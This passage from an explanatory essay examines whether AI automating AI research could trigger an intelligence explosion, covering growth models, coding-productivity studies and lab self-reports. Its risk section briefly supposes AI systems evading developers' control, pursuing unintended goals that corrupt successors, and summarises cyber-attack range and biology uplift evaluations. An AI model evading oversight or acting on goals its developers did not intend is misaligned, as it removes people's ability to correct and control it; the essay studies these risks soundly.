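Compute could also limit the final training run, because some algorithmic improvements apparently help only when there is a lot of compute to use them on. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. This contradicts the way researchers usually treat algorithmic efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, so that an algorithm twice as efficient is equivalent to having twice as many chips.

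Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With training compute at 100 and efficiency at 50, capability is 5,000. Raising efficiency to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Beyond that point, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but capability wouldn't increase until somebody built more chips.

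But laboratories may have found large-scale improvements because they were looking for them. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold each year since 2010, so leading companies had little reason to search for methods that get more out of a fixed amount. If the supply of chips stopped growing, their researchers would have that reason, as academics with small budgets do now. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible if research changes direction in this way. There is no record of a leading laboratory working for years with a fixed supply of compute, so past data can't show how well one would do.

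### The tasks left to people

Whitfill and Wu's model starts from an AI system that can do everything a researcher does. Until one exists, people have to do some of the work, such as choosing which problems are worth pursuing. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models this stage in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that people have to do. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 between them.

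If half of research tasks still require people, unlimited AI labour can raise research output at most 6-fold, even with everyone working on those tasks. If a tenth require people, the limit is about 370-fold, and if a hundredth do, it is over 100,000-fold. In this model, some tasks always require people, so the bottleneck never disappears, but growth can still accelerate if the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough.

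Automating more tasks is not enough either, because the number of chips that run AI researchers is also fixed, and spreading them over more tasks leaves less computing power for each. AI systems therefore also have to get more work out of each chip. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires both kinds of progress, and that the slower one determines whether growth accelerates. He expresses each as a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1.

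Tadepalli's estimate for the range of tasks AI can do relies on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. He assumes that each time task length doubles, the share of research tasks longer than that falls by the same percentage, and he gets a return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary each input according to its uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time.

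The 49 percent figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens 85 percent of the time in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training. If either limit binds, the chance of an explosion is lower than in his simulations. The time horizon may also overstate AI's ability, because completing a task half the time is far from being able to take it over.

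### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask how much a slightly better model speeds up research now, with whatever bottlenecks exist. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

1. *The return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that research staff and experimental compute have too. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.
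2. *The increase in research productivity from one more ECI point.* They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. *The gain in ECI from better algorithms.* A model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the units of their formula, this is 6.5.

Growth accelerates if the product of the two numbers is above 1, so one more ECI point must make research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

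For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff who answered a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

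The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the survey asked only about staff productivity, while research also depends on compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is about 1, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises the productivity of research as a whole by only about 3 percent per point.

But the gain per point may have risen over time, which an average would not show. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have been worth about 19 percent, above the threshold.

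The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If research inputs were instead growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent. Inputs may be growing faster than before, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

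In a note published by METR, two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation can't yet show which side of the threshold AI companies are on, so it is best read as a list of what they would need to measure.

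### Data, and what AI gets better at

An AI system may also run short of training data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can supply examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that already outperforms them.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data would limit AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who argued that most progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Some of those improvements, such as filtering out low-quality text, can probably be made only once. But Ho and colleagues concluded in a 2024 study that most algorithmic progress allows models to learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less.

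In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting models attempt a task, check the result automatically and learn from successful attempts. This method is far better suited to AI research, where agents get quick feedback, than to teaching or managing people, where results are slow and hard to score.

This difference is one reason an acceleration might be limited to the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow* capabilities. Whether *broad* capabilities, the ones useful in the rest of the economy, also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks as improvements accumulate.

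Suppose the loop has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1 percent rise in efficiency weakens the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.2 percent, perhaps because data from schools and offices is scarce. The strength that matters for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

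Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI could solve old problems in mathematics and transform software while progress in messier fields remained slow. In that case, a rising score on an index such as the ECI could overstate AI's wider usefulness, because tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

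## What happened when AI took over part of coding and research

Since 2025, software companies have provided a rough test of Chollet's argument. AI became much better at one part of their work, writing code, while people planned, checked and released software at about the same speed as before. If improving one component mostly moves the bottleneck, these companies should have far more code but only a little more finished software. AI developers write software too, so if better coding strongly helps them improve AI, which then codes even better, AI progress should be speeding up.

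### Early trials of coding tools

The first AI coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. In three field experiments, companies gave such an assistant to randomly chosen developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

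By contrast, METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who were working on large projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

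METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. The slowdown found in the original trial is therefore out of date, but the gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is still a reason to be careful with self-reported gains.

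### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

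By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Because part of that rise might have happened without AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Its main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

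The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. But these figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth.

The limit moved to review. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

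| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review that included a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number that received a written human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds. But reviewers spent most of their extra effort on approvals without comment. Pull requests that the company attributed to AI also took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging.

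Chollet would have predicted that the bottleneck would shift from writing code to reviewing it. He would have found it harder to explain how the company partly relieved that bottleneck by using AI to review code too. It is still unclear how well AI reviewers replace human ones. Developers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure misses security holes, service failures and code that nobody will be able to maintain in two years.

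Developers elsewhere also seem to be reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a small number of prolific AI users may account for much of it.

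*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

The gain at the company also depended on the age of the code. AI adoption raised output by about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and monthly spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. AI laboratories have similar advantages, so they may be closer to this bound than most companies.

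### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work into its later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared the changes in their output.

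The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that write code alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
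|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent in total, but releases rose by only 30 percent. These totals were calculated by adding separate estimates for different groups of developers, rather than by measuring one group that adopted all three tools. The release total also leaves out any effect of autonomous agents, because those agents can't publish releases themselves.

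Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, and they may have done so when they were about to work harder anyway. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23 percent rise. Even if that entire rise came from bias in the method, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the rise in commits associated with the AI tools.

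They then fitted a version of the CES formula to the autocomplete results. In this version, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two at 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Under the formula, if AI helped only with writing code, releases could rise by at most about 9 percent, however much code AI wrote.

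Developers who adopted interactive agents raised their releases by 20 percent, more than twice this ceiling. The results for files, commits and pull requests also exceeded the model's predictions. If the model is right, the agents must have helped with later stages as well. The ceiling held for autocomplete until AI could do some of the work in the next stage. However, the model is highly simplified and assumes the same σ at every stage.

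People also have to use the additional software. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. Google's store and the Chrome store for browser extensions also gained more new products, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little. In all four, the new products together got no more use in their first three months than earlier ones had. The new products may be worse, or people may have limited time to discover and try apps. Business software, which these stores mostly leave out, might differ.

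### Practice or better models

The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. This matters for the feedback loop because each new model can bring further gains, whereas practice stops adding to them once everyone is practised.

At the company with the doubling target, output rose as developers gained experience with AI. But the models improved over the same months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of better models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, its effect looked as large as those of real releases.

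Demirer and colleagues had a better way to isolate the effect of improved models. They looked only at developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch. These developers' gain in commits leveled off under two successive versions of the underlying model, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the period, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models caused most of the increase, although the developers studied were a self-selected group of enthusiasts.

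### What the laboratories report about themselves

Outsiders cannot fully check the figures that AI companies publish on their own use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

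In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Anthropic also reports gains in research itself. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

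In another project, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the question and designed the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

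Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done instead. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 over the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. The newer model therefore did better on the same decisions, at least in that judge's opinion. The percentages don't show that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor.

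Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move. It says that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck, followed by deciding which experiments are worth running. It has already seen such a shift in computer security, where Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software within weeks, and the bottleneck is now repairing them quickly enough.

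In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

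Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Agents did extremely well in Anthropic's safety project, where they could measure their progress with a score, but badly here, where experts had to judge whether the answer was any good. The contrast is suggestive, though two papers are a very small sample.

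### Whether AI progress as a whole sped up

Faster coding accelerates AI progress only if it also leads to better models sooner. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest available measure of model capability. According to Epoch, the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Coding agents can't have started that acceleration, because Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code ten months later. The pace has hardly changed since then, with the best score rising from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

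The steady inputs described earlier would produce roughly the same result. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their product grows 12- to 15-fold. At about 4.5 points per doubling, that would add 16 to 18 points a year to the index. The index therefore provides no evidence that AI sped up progress beyond this rate. But reliable figures for training compute since 2024 are scarce, and if its growth has slowed, something else must have made up the difference.

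METR's time horizon shows faster progress, and Anthropic notes that the horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. But METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to measure it properly. The measure therefore stopped working in the same months that AI took over the most research.

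Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the expected acceleration had not appeared, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. However, AI could have sped up progress by 40 or 50 percent without doubling it.

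### What a steady trend can hide

Steady progress seems to show that the loop is weak. It could also mean that AI's help is growing while something else holds progress back by about the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues give an equation that separates these forces:

Proportional change in the growth rate = λ × (growth of research effort) − (1 − φ) × (growth of algorithmic efficiency)

As before, φ measures how past discoveries affect present research, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds it up. The trend is steady when the two terms on the right are equal. The table describes three hypothetical AI developers, all with λ = 0.8, whose algorithms triple in efficiency every year.

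| | Weak loop | Harder problems | Slower hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Yearly growth in research effort from staff and chips | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in research effort from better AI | none | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Total strength of the feedback | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At the developer facing harder problems, AI adds a great deal of research effort, but only enough to keep the trend going, because new improvements have become much harder to find. At the developer that is hiring more slowly, AI makes up for slower growth in staff and chips. All three developers would show the same trend, so the trend alone can't distinguish between them.

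The difference would appear if conditions changed. If all three stopped adding staff and chips, algorithms would become 2.3 times as efficient over the following year at the weak-loop and harder-problems developers, and 2.6 times as efficient at the slower-hiring one. If AI's contribution to the loop doubled instead, the loop's total strength would stay at 0.4 at the weak-loop developer, rise to 0.7 at the harder-problems developer, and reach the threshold of 1 at the slower-hiring developer.

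So the lack of a visible acceleration is good evidence that AI companies are not in the middle of an explosion, but much weaker evidence of how far they are from one.

### Measurements that would settle it

Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* divides the loop into quantities that a laboratory could measure separately:

- how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity
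- how much of that gain survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system
- how much harder the improvement makes further progress
- how long a full round takes

Whether improvements build on each other depends on a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It equals the potential gain from an improvement, times the share of that gain that reaches the next system, divided by the increase in difficulty. If it is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 20 percent, 60 percent of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 10 percent harder. The number is then 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 1.2. If a review backlog reduced the share to 40 percent, it would be 0.8. The same AI model could therefore start a self-amplifying process in one laboratory and not in another.

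At 1.2, an extra improvement would grow by at most 20 percent per round. If a round takes six months, that is at most 44 percent a year, so a small lead would take almost two years to double and could easily go unnoticed at first.

Measuring a single company could also miss the feedback loop. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither would sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain it. Improvements spread between companies through published research, staff who change jobs and widely sold AI models.

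Feedback below 1 can also speed up progress. In one of Burtsev's illustrative simulations, feedback never exceeds 1 but still brings a distant capability milestone forward from year 96 to year 74. He chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, not to forecast dates.

AI companies could easily supply some of the missing measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how research budgets are divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how fast each part is growing, which would distinguish the slower-hiring developer from the other two. A randomised trial that gave some research teams a better model than others could show how much the extra capability adds, and so identify the weak-loop developer. Cunningham and colleagues also want to compare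 what AI, people and mixed teams achieve per dollar on real training problems, which are usually messier than benchmark questions.

They also suggest estimating how much a laboratory gets from AI systems by the share of its research budget that it spends on running them, which works if the laboratory spends its money where it helps most. In their model, the gain in research from one more ECI point is this share multiplied by a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Estimates based on work from 2023 put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15 percent threshold for acceleration, a laboratory would then have to spend half of its research budget on running AI systems at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower.

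No laboratory publishes the share of its research compute that coding agents use. The 100-fold rise that OpenAI reported for its coding agents implies that their share started at 1 percent or less, but does not show how high it is now.

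## What limited gains mean for catastrophic risk

A feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion could still make AI far more capable within a year or two. Some catastrophe scenarios, in which a single project starts with a small lead and overpowers the rest of the world within weeks, are hard to imagine without something close to an explosion. Others only require an AI system to become capable enough to disable a power grid, help a small group make a biological weapon, or evade its developers' control. Once a system can do one of these things, it makes little difference whether its capability later levels off.

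### Why a ceiling doesn't make something safe

Yudkowsky's Arbital article "Harmless supernova fallacy" describes the mistake of concluding that something is harmless because it is bounded. A supernova releases a finite amount of energy, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it. The comparison doesn't show that AI's limits are high, because harmless things such as candle flames are also bounded.

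Even a tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress each year, would leave institutions far behind. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. At ten times the pace, those 40 months would contain about 33 years of progress.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists other dangers that don't depend on an explosion. Each new model might be so much more capable than the last that society has no chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate systems. A single AI system with goals its developers didn't intend could corrupt all its successors. Faster progress would also make a lead over rivals matter more. If one company is six months ahead of another and both are moving at ten times the usual pace, the gap between their systems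 equals five years of ordinary progress, which might be enough for the leader to dominate.

technologik replies that automated research should speed up safety work as well, because monitoring, robustness and control depend on much of the same engineering, and customers don't want agents that misbehave. That is probably right for faults that customers notice. But AI has helped most with research where results are easy to score, and nobody has a good score for how a system will behave in a situation it has never met. The post also assumes that AI systems will go on following instructions, which is the very thing in doubt in scenarios where developers lose control. And an obedient system is no protection against misuse, since it may obey the attacker.

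### Three and a half years of progress in one

In *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speedup*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examines how much a weak feedback loop could achieve once AI can do all AI research and development. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a machine-written summary of his post, reports his result as 3.5 years of progress in the first year, with a feedback strength *r* of 0.7 and no growth in computing power.

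Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines this *r* as the growth rate of outputs divided by the growth rate of inputs. If research inputs grow by 10 percent a year and *r* is 0.7, software improves by 7 percent a year. This *r* is different from the exponent in the growth equation used earlier, but the threshold for acceleration is still 1, so at 0.7 each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last.

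How much longer each doubling takes depends on λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated research. If AI labour grows in step with software and compute is not a bottleneck, the research equation that Whitfill and Wu used implies that each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table, calculated from this formula, shows how much faster software progress would have to be at the moment of full automation to give 3.5 years of progress in the first year. The calculation assumes that software normally supplies half of AI progress and has to supply all of it when there are no new chips.

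| *r* | λ | Each doubling takes | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | the same time | 7 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 9% longer | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 16% longer | 19 times |
| 0.7 | 1 | 35% longer | 62 times |

These are not Greenblatt's parameters, but they show that an estimate like his is most open to doubt in the size of the initial jump it assumes. A large gain in the first year requires a large jump at the start, and a weaker loop requires an even larger one.

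Greenblatt and Lifland give an argument for a large jump in AI progress in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

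The argument is weaker than it looks because losing researchers can slow progress far more than adding them speeds it up. In the CES formula with equal weights and σ at 0.5, cutting a company's researchers to a tenth divides its progress by 5.5, while having ten times as many multiplies it by only 1.8. The thought experiment is good evidence that researchers matter today, but weaker evidence of how much a thousand times as many would add.

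Greenblatt lowers his estimate to about 2.5 years of progress because his model jumps from no automation to full automation, while in practice earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. He also looked at a run of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from a separate group, that barely misses a software-only explosion. In that run, AI makes a little over two years of progress in the first year, enough to go from automating AI research to outperforming top human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely. He warns that computing power may be growing more slowly by then, which would make a "year of progress" smaller than it is now.

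Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates a slightly different quantity, the lasting pace of progress after automation if computing power keeps growing. More chips can then run more and better AI researchers, and a feedback loop below the threshold still multiplies the effect. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further two-thirds of a percent, then four-ninths, and so on. The total is 3 percent, so the loop triples the growth rate without making it accelerate. Using his best guesses, Davidson gets software progress 3.3 times faster than today and overall AI progress 2.1 times faster.

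These estimates all fall between two and four years of progress in one year, but they share many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the LessWrong comments on Greenblatt's post *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speedup*, one commenter thought there might be no speed-up at all, because current models learn deep new skills only when developers train the next version, so AI researchers might reason very fast but still learn slowly. Greenblatt replied that a system with this weakness would have automated perhaps 98 percent of AI research, not all of it. Another commenter argued that good judgement about experiments comes almost entirely from having seen similar experiments, so it would still depend on computing power. Greenblatt mostly referred him to more detailed models.

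The starting point is uncertain too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, about twice his earlier figure, and called his guesses unstable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. Stopping short of full automation offers limited reassurance, because under Amdahl's law research could still go up to 100 times faster with the last 1 percent left to people.

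Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives two examples of what a few years of progress amounts to. GPT-2, which could barely hold a paragraph together, came three years before the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after it. Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so 3.5 years of progress would be a rise of about 3,000-fold. One commenter complained that the paper doesn't stress enough how crude such estimates are. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the smaller figures as well as the larger ones.

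### Computer networks and laboratories

The environmental limits Chollet describes may be a safeguard. Even if a model improves very quickly, an attacker still has to act in the world, where practical obstacles may hinder them. These obstacles are much greater in some fields than in others.

In computer security, the target is already digital. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same limit on how much text it could read and write. Raising that limit tenfold improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person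 running the model. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

Capability rose from almost nothing to an occasional complete success in under two years, and explaining that rise doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. On a second range, imitating an industrial control system, the best models in the 2026 study completed an average of fewer than two of the seven steps.

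Defenders can use the same models to search their own software first, which ought to help them. However, the two sides face different bottlenecks. Mythos Preview found serious weaknesses faster than people could repair them. A repair doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it, and an attacker needs only one machine that is still unrepaired.

In biology, somebody has to do the laboratory work by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a longer biological workflow. The main outcome was whether they completed the core of that workflow. 5.2 percent did so with AI and 6.6 percent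 without it, which was not a significant difference.

Those percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a modest benefit.

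A second trial points to the hands-on work as the reason. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

These limited gains do not show that biology is safe. If success depends on knowledge multiplied by practical skill, as in Kremer's O-ring model, better advice adds little for someone with almost no skill but much more for someone who already has it. Hong and colleagues tested only beginners. No randomised laboratory trial has yet reported on models from 2026, and automated laboratories may replace some of the handwork. Evidence from the two fields suggests that a jump in model capability could affect computer networks within days but would take longer to have an effect in biology, where people still have to obtain materials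 and experiments can fail.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the outside world will slow AI down nearly everywhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products on it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work, as factory owners did around the electric motor. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine.

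Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from *power*, the ability to change one's environment. People have always gained power much more through their tools and institutions than through their brains, and a clever AI system gets power only if somebody gives it access to money, machines or decisions. They therefore expect people to keep control by ordinary means such as audits, access limits and fail-safes, and think a growing share of human work will be supervising AI. Their position is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but adds a political account of power and control.

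Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that many people in cautious professions, including doctors and lawyers, had begun to use chatbots at work without waiting for approval. They also doubted that the speed at which people adopted past technologies is a good guide for AI systems that could handle their own adoption.

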